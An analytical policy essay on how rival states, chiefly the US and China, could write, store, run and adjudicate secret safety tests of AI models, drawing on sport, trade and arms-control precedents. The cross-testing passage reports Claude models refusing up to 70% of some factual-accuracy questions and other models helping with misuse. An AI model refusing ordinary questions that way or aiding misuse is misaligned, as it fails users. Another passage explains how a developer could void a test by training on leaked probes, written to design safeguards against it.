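The agreement should list the permitted grounds for a dispute: a faulty probe, a technical breakdown, a scoring error, a leak, a broken rule, or a biased official. B should not be able to contest the 5% limit after failing, since it accepted that limit beforehand. The adjudicator should refuse to consider whether A wanted the test as a pretext for sanctions, because it cannot determine that from the probes.

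Only governments can bring cases at the World Trade Organization, but in sport, athletes can bring their own. B's developer knows its model best, so it should be able to complain without its government's help. Otherwise, B's government might drop a good complaint in exchange for something unrelated, such as lower tariffs.

Complaints about AI models need short deadlines, since developers replace their models every few months. But a deadline can defeat a good complaint. The American gymnast Jordan Chiles won a bronze medal at the 2024 Olympics after her coach questioned her score and the judges raised it. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which settles disputes between athletes and sports bodies, found that the coach had missed the one-minute deadline by four seconds, and Chiles lost the medal. Mondaq's *Swiss Federal Supreme Court grants Jordan Chiles request for review* explains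 that Chiles submitted video evidence the next day, but the arbitrators could not consider it because they had already announced their decision. In January 2026, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court set the ruling aside. According to Homburger, the law firm that represented Chiles, it was only the sixth time the court had reopened an arbitration ruling in this way.

A reasonable rule for AI would allow ten days for ordinary complaints, with an exception for evidence that nobody could have produced in time. The original result should stand until the adjudicator decides, so that B gains nothing by delay.

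B also needs a reason not to dispute all 12 failures automatically. PeerBench, proposed by Wohnig and colleagues, would require participants to pay a deposit and lose it for misconduct, but a government could easily afford that. A limit on the number of complaints B can lose would work better. Professional tennis used such a limit when players challenged line calls. If B must stop after five rejected complaints, and the adjudicator wrongly upholds one complaint in ten, B's chance of having three failures wrongly struck out falls from 11% to about 3%. A state with many good complaints would lose nothing, because successful complaints would not count against the limit.

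### Reading a secret probe

B can hardly dispute a probe it has never seen, but once B's experts have read it, the custodian can't safely use it again. PeerBench would show reviewers small random samples of a live test as images they cannot copy. This would stop them from taking files away, but they could still remember what they read.

British courts handle secret evidence more strictly. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, reads the evidence and argues on behalf of the person it concerns, but generally may not discuss the case with that person afterwards. This would work badly for a test of an AI model, because the advocate would need to ask B's engineers why the model answered as it did.

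It is simpler to let B's representative read the disputed probes and then retire them, which would mean losing 12 probes in the example. The adjudicator could publish a short reason for each decision, such as "the translation changed the meaning", without printing the probe.

The states also have to agree how sure the adjudicator must be. The OPCW team that investigated chemical attacks in Syria used the standard of "reasonable grounds", which the United Nations' disarmament research institute describes as common practice in international fact-finding (UNIDIR, 2021). Anti-doping rules require "comfortable satisfaction", which is more than a balance of probabilities but less than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

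The adjudicator could strike a single probe if it is more likely than not to be faulty. Mistaken strikes do little harm if the adjudicator applies the same standard to probes that the model passed. Annulling a whole test is more serious and should require clear evidence of a fault that could have changed the result. Sometimes that evidence can be found without reading the probes, as when the published commitment does not match the probes that the tester used.

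### Who may sit in judgment

In September 2018, testers visited the home of Sun Yang, a Chinese Olympic swimming champion, to collect blood and urine. Sun questioned their credentials and refused to let them leave with his blood. The international swimming federation cleared him, but the World Anti-Doping Agency appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which banned him for eight years (CAS, *Sun Yang is found guilty of a doping offense*, 2020). His case is separate from that of the 23 swimmers.

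Franco Frattini, a former Italian foreign minister, chaired the arbitrators. In 2018 and 2019, he had posted tweets about the treatment of animals in China that contained "extreme anti-Chinese language", according to Global Arbitration News. Frattini "vigorously contested" the charge of bias, Sports Integrity Initiative reports. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court annulled the ruling in December 2020, according to CMS's *Swiss Supreme Court annuls CAS award in Sun Yang case*. The tweets gave an outsider good reason to doubt Frattini's impartiality, so the court did not have to find that he had actually treated Sun unfairly.

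Sun had 30 days to challenge the ruling, but he learned of the tweets from an article published after that deadline, as Practical Law's *CAS award in Sun Yang case annulled for arbitrator bias* (2021) explains. CAS argued that he was too late. The court accepted the complaint, but Swiss law requires a party to raise such an objection as soon as it learns of the grounds. An AI agreement could copy that rule and also require adjudicators to disclose their public statements before they hear a case.

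New arbitrators heard the case in 2021. They also found Sun guilty and said he had acted recklessly, but they reduced the ban to four years and three months. Both panels thought the offence alone deserved four years. The bans differed because Sun had an earlier violation, from 2014, and new rules allowed more flexibility in punishing a second offence (Court of Arbitration for Sport, 2021). The Swiss court upheld the ruling in February 2022, by which time the dispute had lasted more than three years and required six decisions from that court alone (Lenz & Staehelin, *Final CAS Award in Sun Yang case upheld*). If a dispute over an AI test took that long, the model would probably be obsolete before anyone knew whether it had passed.

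Judges can also cause trouble by consulting the wrong experts. The European Union bans meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada won a WTO case against the ban in 1998 and later imposed extra tariffs on European goods. The EU then said that new studies justified its ban, and brought a case against the tariffs. Two of the six scientists the WTO panel consulted had helped prepare the international risk assessments that the EU's studies disputed, so the panel was in effect asking them to judge a criticism of their own work.

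In *Continued Suspension* (2008), the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that consulting these two experts had been unfair to the EU. It threw out the panel's main findings on the science but could not replace them with its own, so after four years of litigation nobody had decided whether the EU's evidence was good enough.

By the same reasoning, someone who helped write a probe should not advise on whether it is fair. This rule is hard to follow in AI, because few people understand dangerous-capability tests well, and most of them have worked for a developer, a government institute or a group that writes tests. The two states should therefore approve a list of advisers before any dispute begins, when neither knows which side a particular adviser would help.

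### Challenge inspections

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member that accuses another of breaking the treaty can demand a challenge inspection of any place under the other's control. The accused state has no right to refuse, but it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states, can stop an inspection that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. It must decide within 12 hours, by a three-quarters majority of all its members, which is 31 votes. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, calculates that the accuser needs eleven supporters to prevent the Council from stopping the inspection. If both the accuser and the accused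 sit on the Council, only 39 members can vote, so nine supporters are enough.

The inspection goes ahead unless the Council stops it. Afterwards, the Council considers whether the accuser abused its rights and, if so, whether the accuser should pay some of the cost. The same sequence would suit complaints about probes. The adjudicator would hear every complaint unless a large majority of its members quickly rejected it as frivolous, and would consider any abuse of the right to complain afterwards.

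But nobody knows how well this works in practice. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no state had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, although inspectors regularly train for one.

Greengarden gives several reasons why states might hesitate to request an inspection. The accuser has to explain its suspicions, which could expose its spies. The United States accused Iran in 2000 of still making chemical weapons but never asked for an inspection, perhaps for this reason. The accused state might retaliate by demanding an inspection of its own. If the inspectors found nothing, many governments would take that as proof of innocence. States also disagree about the rules. China, Russia and Iran have argued that an accuser must try every form of consultation first, while the EU says it need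 not.

Disuse may also have made the procedure harder to use. Bertha (2021) argues in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the first challenge inspection would now attract enormous attention, which would make an inconclusive result more damaging. The Arms Control Association (2021) urged members to set a precedent, but none has done so.

These explanations are plausible, but states also had easier options. The OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Germany, Ukraine and Britain. In several cases the host had asked for help, so the inspectors did not have to enter an accused country against its will.

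Article IX also offers a milder procedure, in which the Council passes on a request for clarification and the other state has ten days to answer. Even with this deadline, a dispute can stay open for months. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain made such a request on 5 March 2026, and Russia responded on 13 March, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). France wrote to the OPCW again on 4 May, 60 days after the request, the point at which a dissatisfied state may ask for a special session of all the members.

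If complaining about a probe amounted to a public accusation, states might complain only in emergencies or not at all. The adjudicator could prevent this by checking 20 random probes after every test, even if no one had complained. Finding a fault would then be routine, and B could ask for a few more checks without accusing A of anything.

### Corrections in AI benchmarking

Wohnig and colleagues list the lack of an appeals process as one of the weaknesses of AI evaluation. When a benchmark contains mistakes, its owner or other researchers usually correct them when they choose to.

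The largest corrections have changed scores substantially. In 2024, OpenAI asked 93 software developers to check 1,699 randomly chosen problems from SWE-bench, the original version of the software test that CAISI later used on DeepSeek V4. They rejected 68% of the problems, often because the automatic scoring could mark a correct solution wrong. OpenAI kept 500 sound problems, and GPT-4o's score rose from 16% to 33%. Choosing the problems at random avoided the bias that arises when a developer disputes only its failures. However, OpenAI organised the check while its own model was being tested, which a rival state would not accept.

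Also in 2024, researchers estimated that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, contained errors. In the invented dispute between A and B, the model's score was only one percentage point from the limit. A test with as many faulty questions as MMLU could not reliably settle such a case, no matter how good the adjudicator was.

PeerBench has a more formal procedure. Besides the reviewers' ratings, it lets anyone report a fault once a test is public, and the platform's central server can act on the report. But it has no independent judge to hear an appeal from a state that the other reviewers have outvoted.

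*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) relies more on rules fixed in advance. If a measure of contamination reaches 0.40, which suggests that the model has seen the questions before, the framework excludes that benchmark for that model. It records the result as "not applicable" instead of zero, so a missing measurement does not look like a failure. Anyone who wants a summary score must choose and record the weights before scoring begins.

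Automatic rules leave less room for favouritism, but a tested state could exploit this one. If B expected its model to fail, its developer could train the model on leaked probes until the contamination measure reached the limit. The test would then give no result, which B might prefer to a failure. For a test between rivals, contamination should therefore lead to a retest with fresh probes, with no certificate for the model in the meantime.

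### A court that one state can close

The Appellate Body, which decided the hormones case, has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because it has too few judges. It should have seven, three of whom hear each case, and every WTO member has to agree to each appointment. The United States complained that the judges had exceeded their powers, and it blocked all new appointments from 2017.

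A state that loses before a WTO panel can now block the ruling by appealing to an appeals court that has no judges. In December 2022, a panel ruled in China's favour against American tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed the following month, so the ruling has no legal force. The EU, China and other members have set up a substitute appeals process among themselves, but the United States has not joined it.

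WTO panels have continued to work because the WTO's Director-General can appoint their members if the two sides cannot agree. An AI agreement should have a similar rule for every seat, so that neither A nor B can stop the adjudicator from working by refusing to nominate anyone.

The inquiries into chemical attacks in Syria also show why it matters whether one state can block an investigation. Until 2017, a joint team from the United Nations and the OPCW could name those responsible. Russia then vetoed an extension of the team's mandate in the Security Council. No state has a veto in the OPCW, and its members voted 82 to 24 in 2018 to let its own staff identify the culprits, as UNIDIR recounts. Some opponents wanted to protect Syria, but others feared the OPCW was exceeding its powers.

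A government that cannot block an adjudicator may prefer to leave the agreement. Limiting the adjudicator to the listed grounds, and to remedies the states have approved in advance, would make withdrawal less likely.

### If the loser ignores the ruling

Many rulings on probes don't require a government to do anything. If the adjudicator strikes three probes, the custodian changes the public result from 6% to 4.6%, even if A objects. Rulings are harder to enforce when a government has to act, such as by lifting a ban or keeping a dangerous model off the market.

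Sports rulings work because the federations decide who may compete, and a swimmer has nowhere else to compete. Trade rulings depend on retaliation. In the dispute over beef hormones, the WTO allowed the United States to impose extra tariffs on $116.8 million of European goods a year, but the EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef. The two sides settled in 2009, in effect letting the EU keep breaking the rule in exchange for a larger import quota for hormone-free beef.

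The OPCW can suspend a member's rights. In July 2020, its Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons and the facilities that made them. Syria declared nothing, and in April 2021 it lost its vote. The suspension did not change the government's behaviour either. The Arms Control Association wants members to specify beforehand which rights a violator risks losing, so that the penalty does not depend on a political argument after the offence.

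Suspending B's right to nominate authors and adjudicators would be a poor penalty in an AI agreement, because B's rivals would then write and judge the next test, making B's original complaint true. The agreement could instead let B keep that right but withhold certificates from its other models until it complied. If A banned a model that had passed, the agreement could release B from submitting its next model. If B withheld it, the model could not earn a certificate, but A would also lose the chance to test it.

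## Which bodies could do this work

Somebody would have to employ people to write the tests, store the sealed probes, run the computers and pay the adjudicators. A suitable body must have the means and technical skill to do at least one of these jobs, and be acceptable to both the United States and China. Acceptance is the hardest condition to meet, and it depends on talks between the two governments that have barely started.

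### Where the talks stand

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. The first was held in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to hold another round by November and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. In mid-November there was still no public information on who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

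Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised AI testing in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Treasury released the text the same day, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). An exchange of practices is much less than a joint test, because each government can listen to the other and change nothing. Secretary of State Marco Rubio was more cautious that day, saying officials had talked "at a technical level" but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

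Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua's account mentions neither testing nor a new round of the dialogue. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but the report is unconfirmed and gives no details.

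Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due in November. Neither government appears to have announced since then that it happened. Officials may have met privately, or the Shenzhen meeting may have replaced the round. The two presidents were expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What China has said

China's government does not seem to have taken a public position on joint testing. In September, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI and China was ready to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

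A commentary linked to Chinese state media, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, suggested three subjects for the November round: how to classify and grade risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to give more countries a voice. Joint testing is not among them, but grading risks would be a necessary first step, because two governments that disagree about which behaviour counts as a serious loss of control can't agree on tests to detect it.

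Some Chinese scientists have gone further. In July 2025, the eminent Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao met the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others in Shanghai. Their joint statement called for a technically competent international body through which national safety authorities would share information about risks and work towards standard evaluation procedures. In Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, because an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. This proposal comes closer to testing than anything on the state-media list.

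Current and former American officials have given China reasons to be wary. In May, Bessent said the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI guardrails and then spread them to the world (The Daily Signal, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In July, former American officials said safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Any safety talks would reveal something about the other side's risks, so the July statement doesn't prove bad faith. But a Chinese official who already suspected that a test was a cover for espionage could cite it as evidence.

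### The Network

The Network has more experience of joint testing than any other group of governments. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it dropped "Safety" from its name and narrowed its aim to the science of measuring and evaluating AI. The UK is its coordinator for 2026.

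The new aim might make the Network slightly easier for China to work with, because discussing how to measure something sounds less like an accusation than discussing whether a Chinese model is safe. But it also moves the Network further from being an inspectorate. The Network writes guidance and runs exercises, but has no power to demand a model or decide a complaint.

In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points on which the members agreed. Several would suit a test between rivals. Evaluators should fix their objectives before designing a test, check transcripts for errors, estimate uncertainty, and consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures. The members also want evaluations to be transparent and, in principle, repeatable by others, which is hard to reconcile with secrecy. A secret test could satisfy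 this only if the custodian let a second tester run it.

The members also listed five open questions:

- whether evaluators should start from a theory of how the thing they measure could cause harm
- what to prioritise when money and time are short
- what information to share
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test whole AI systems, including their tools and filters, instead of models alone

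The members met again in Seoul in July and completed their first guidance document, for independent evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that three of them also published answers to some of the open questions. Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible about a test's purpose and methods, but withholding material such as datasets on hacking or on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. Readers could then see how a test was meant to work. But rivals would most want to test each other on hacking and these hazards, so the tested state still could not read the probes it cared about most.

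France's institute recommends settling first which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. Rivals would therefore need to agree beforehand on both the pass mark and what happens after a failure. Singapore's institute discusses how to test whole systems in realistic surroundings. This would matter if one state tested its rival's model without the safety filters it is always sold with. The members plan to give particular attention to AI agents in their next guidance.

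The Network could therefore supply good authors and testers, but China is unlikely to accept them as neutral while it remains outside the Network. Six of the eight member countries besides the United States are American treaty allies, and the guidance from Seoul builds on an American government document, NIST AI 800-2. When the United States signed an AI supply-chain agreement with nine countries in November, the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive" groupings in AI, as 曾 (2026) reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*. Mao was not talking about the Network, but China could easily object to it on the same grounds.

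China could join the Network, where it would help write the methods that CAISI uses and give other members access to expertise on Chinese models. The United States would probably resist, since members share experience of testing for dangerous abilities. A smaller step would be to invite Chinese institutes to exercises that use only public probes and public models. This would reveal few secrets, and it would add scorers who know the language. In the third joint test, Chinese scorers could have checked whether the AI judges were really too strict in Mandarin. The Network's guidance is also public, so a US–China panel could adopt parts of it without China joining.

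### A United Nations or treaty body

The United Nations has the widest membership of any candidate, and China prefers it. Its General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members who serve as individuals. The panel summarises research for governments in a yearly report, but it has no laboratory and does not test models. The United States voted against the appointment of its members in February 2026. On 19 November, Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

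In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in Shanghai. The proposal emphasises development and helping poorer countries to use AI. If the organisation held secret tests, it would have the Network's weakness in reverse, because Americans would assume that the Chinese government could influence its staff. Both bodies could still prepare their own members for a joint scheme. The Shanghai organisation could, for example, train people to write tests if their countries have no AI testing institute.

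A new treaty could create a body designed for testing. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a draft treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Article XIII would let the treaty's technical body require tests of models, choose the methods, and run the tests at its own facilities or in data centres it monitors. The body could tell governments which tests it ran and summarise the results for them. A government would get access to another country's model only if the owner agreed.

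A single body that served as author, custodian and tester would answer the charge that one rival wrote and ran the test, since neither the United States nor China could slant it alone. It would also reduce the danger of espionage, because the rivals would see summaries rather than model weights. But one staff would hold a great deal of power. A state that distrusted the body's experts would have no independent author or tester to turn to, so at least the adjudicator should belong to another organisation.

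Getting governments to sign the draft would also be much harder than getting them to agree on a testing scheme, because the draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about 20 times that many. The two governments would therefore have to agree to stop making more powerful AI in the usual way before they got a neutral tester. People who think superintelligence could kill everyone may find that condition reasonable, but neither government has shown any sign of accepting it. A treaty could copy Article XIII without the ban.

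Even a modest treaty would take years. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, after more than a decade of negotiations, and it took effect in 1997. A body created by treaty would then need to hire engineers, buy computers and earn a reputation. A treaty makes more sense for securing a scheme that already works than for starting one.

Adjudicating is the job that an existing international body is best prepared to do. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, founded in 1899, organises arbitration for states, and both China and the United States are members. Under widely used arbitration rules, its Secretary-General can choose an authority to appoint arbitrators if the parties cannot agree. An AI agreement could use this procedure to fill a vacant seat. The court has no expertise in AI, but it would only need to help select people who have it.

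Its record also shows that a respected institution can do little when a powerful state loses a case and rejects the ruling. In 2016, a tribunal that the court administered rejected most of China's legal claims in the South China Sea. China had refused to take part and did not accept the ruling. The United States behaved similarly in 1986, when the International Court of Justice ruled for Nicaragua. Both governments are more likely to accept an outside adjudicator for a narrow question, such as whether a translator changed the meaning of a probe.

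### A neutral state

Singapore is probably the best-placed single country. Its AI Safety Institute has led parts of the Network's exercises and taken part in the double-blind pilot with Google. English and Mandarin are both official languages, and the government has close relations with both rivals. Singapore also has its own reason to want accurate results, because its companies and ministries can choose between American and Chinese models.

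Singapore could provide a site and leave some of the work to others. It could sign an agreement like those Austria has with the IAEA and the Netherlands has with the OPCW, which protect the organisations' buildings and files from the local authorities. The building would hold the sealed probes. Engineers from both rivals would inspect the computers before each test, and the testers would run the models there. Singapore's police could not enter without permission, and neither rival could remove equipment without the other noticing.

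But the host would depend on both sides for things it could not replace. The US government controls exports of American AI chips, so it could delay new equipment. China is one of Singapore's largest trading partners and could also apply pressure. China might doubt Singapore as an author because it belongs to the Network, although this matters less for storage. One small institute also could not write thousands of probes, test dozens of models and judge the complaints.

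Switzerland is another possible host. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the city has a long history of arms control diplomacy. Switzerland and Singapore could also share the role. If Singapore stored the probes and a Swiss institution held one of the keys, the United States or China would have to pressure both governments to get the test opened early.

A neutral host therefore solves part of the custodian's problem but not the test author's, because a Singaporean test question about getting round internet controls would need an answer key just as an American one does.

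### A nonprofit

Nonprofits would be useful custodians and testers in a pilot. They could start much sooner than a treaty body, because no parliament has to approve them. They can also hire specialists without giving each country a quota of posts. MLCommons already keeps hidden prompts for AI developers, and AVERI has run such prompts in a secure enclave.

But both organisations are American. Z.ai has been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List since January 2025, so American exporters need a licence to supply it with controlled goods and technology. An American nonprofit might therefore need a licence to give Z.ai certain software for a test. American courts could also order the nonprofit to hand over records. A Chinese nonprofit would have a similar problem, because China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work.

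One solution would be to register the nonprofit in a third country and have people from several states on its board. Another would be to use two existing nonprofits, one American and one Chinese, neither of which could open the probes alone. The second is easier to set up because it needs no new organisation, but the test would end if either government told its nonprofit to withdraw.

Nonprofits would be weaker adjudicators. A company might accept their decisions because it wants a certificate that customers trust, but a government would question a private organisation's right to rule on its complaint. The nonprofit's only authority would come from an agreement between the governments themselves.

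### A joint US–China group

A joint group would have both rivals' consent from the start. Each state would nominate the same number of people, write half the probes and provide one of the two testers. Both states also have people with the skills to do this work. CAISI could lead the American side. China has no single equivalent, but the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, brings together several leading universities and institutes.

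Argentina and Brazil set up a similar joint agency for nuclear inspections, ABACC, in 1991. Both had enriched uranium in programmes outside international inspection, and each worried about the other's intentions. Each country appoints two of the agency's four commissioners, and inspectors from each country visit the other's plants. The IAEA also inspects both countries, so other governments do not have to rely on the two neighbours alone.

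ABACC, the nuclear inspection agency run by Argentina and Brazil, is the most encouraging precedent for a joint group, though its founders had an easier task. Both countries had replaced military governments with civilian ones and were becoming friendlier before they created it, and the uranium they had to account for can be weighed. The United States and China are still competing over AI, and they would have to agree on what counts as harmful help from an AI model before they could measure it.

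Political disputes could stop the group's work at any time. The first AI dialogue took place within the trade talks, so either side could suspend testing in a quarrel over tariffs. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that there was new friction over American restrictions on AI chips before the Shenzhen summit. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and export controls. The trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, so a testing group would need a separate agreement that provides a budget and staff for several years.

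Equal numbers also make disputes hard to settle, because a group of six can split three against three, though an outside chair could break the tie. Outsiders would also reassure other countries. If only Americans and Chinese saw the evidence, the two governments could quietly agree to pass each other's models, and a buyer in Brazil or India would have no way to find out.

### Testing each other

Reciprocal testing needs no neutral body. Each government writes its own secret probes, keeps custody of them and uses them to test the other's models.

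In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some outer safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings in August. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but gave more false answers. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models in most tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse.

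Competitors can therefore test each other and still report some results that don't flatter themselves. It helped that each company knew the other was about to publish findings about its models. But both companies are American and deal with the same government, and neither could impose sanctions on the other. Each also used tests it had developed alongside its own models, so even an honest comparison could favour the company that wrote the test.

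The fear of retaliation could discourage governments from cheating. Suppose that A gains g by slanting one test so that B's model fails. With probability q, B notices, and then slants every later test of A's models, which costs A an amount c each time. Let δ be the weight that A gives to each round compared with the one before it. A low δ means that A cares little about the future or expects the arrangement to collapse. Slanting the test does not pay if

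g < q × c × δ/(1 − δ).

Suppose, for illustration, that δ is 0.8 and c is 10, so that δ/(1 − δ) is 4. If B is certain to notice cheating, A must gain more than 40 for it to be worthwhile. If B notices only a quarter of the time, any gain above 10 is enough. Secrecy lowers q, the chance that B notices, because B can't easily recognise a slanted test that it hasn't read. The two sides could raise q by publishing each test after its last use, or by letting the other side's experts read it. Even then, retaliation is a crude remedy, because if B wrongly thinks that A cheated, both countries end up with slanted tests.

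China would also gain more access from a formal, reciprocal exchange than the United States would. CAISI can already download many of the best Chinese models and test them without permission. Leading American companies do not publish the weights of their best models, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. To interest Washington, China might have to offer models that its companies have not released, or tests with help from the developers' engineers.

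### Testing in parallel

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a more modest approach in which each country tests its own models and the two share what they learn about testing methods, without bargaining over what each must do in return. Neither country has to send its model weights abroad or take a test that its rival wrote.

The approach works to the extent that testing is in each country's own interest. If a Chinese model helps a criminal shut down a hospital, the hospital may well be in China, so China would have reason to test for that ability even if the United States did nothing. In arms control, by contrast, a country that destroys missiles while its rival keeps them may be worse off. Sharing a better way to find dangerous behaviour can make both countries safer, and neither has to prove the other used it.

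Parallel testing is the option closest to what Bessent described. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also says that the dialogue will include sharing testing methods. Parallel testing would fit China's interest in common definitions of risk, and it could start small. For example, CAISI and a Chinese institute could run the same 100 public probes on the same downloadable model and compare their scores and transcripts. If the scores differed, they could look for the cause, as teams did in the Network's first exercise. They would reveal no secrets, and they would learn whether they could agree about simple cases before trying difficult ones.

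The weakness of parallel testing is that neither country can check the other's results. A government that says its model passed may have used an easy test, ignored failures or run no test at all. Parallel testing avoids the charge that a rival's test is a pretext, but only because each country tests its own models. It gives a third country little help in choosing between an American model and a Chinese one. Sharing methods is also risky because a technique that brings out a model's full hacking ability in a test could help an attacker do the same.

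Parallel testing is still probably the best place to begin, because it needs the least trust and can produce what every other arrangement requires: common definitions, software that both sides can run, and people who know their counterparts. But it could also become a substitute for anything more demanding, with governments holding friendly workshops for years while each continued to publish whatever it liked about its rival's models.

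### Dividing the jobs

The work could be split among several bodies. A joint US–China group with a few outside members could write the probes, a site in Singapore could hold them, and one tester from each country could run them there. The Permanent Court of Arbitration could help choose an outside chair for the adjudicators. Each body would do the part for which it is most acceptable to the two governments, but every extra body adds delay and another chance of a leak. Neither government has answered most of these proposals, so the judgements below about which bodies they would accept are based on what they have said and done so far.

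| Candidate | Jobs it could do | Acceptable to both? | Technical skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Author, tester | Not to China while it is outside | High |
| UN body | Adjudicator, or choosing one | China probably; the US unlikely | Low in testing |
| China-led organisation | Training authors from its members | The US unlikely | Would have to be built |
| New treaty body | Author, custodian, tester | Not soon | Would have to be built |
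| Singapore | Host, custodian, one of several testers | Possibly, in a limited role | High, but few staff |
| Nonprofit | Custodian, tester | For a pilot, if not under one rival's control | High in a few organisations |
| Joint US–China group | Author, tester; adjudicator only with an outside chair | Possibly, if relations hold | High |
| Reciprocal testing | Each side is author, custodian and tester of its own test | Possibly, though China gains more access | High |
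| Parallel testing | Each side does all four jobs for its own models | The most likely | High, but neither side can check the other |
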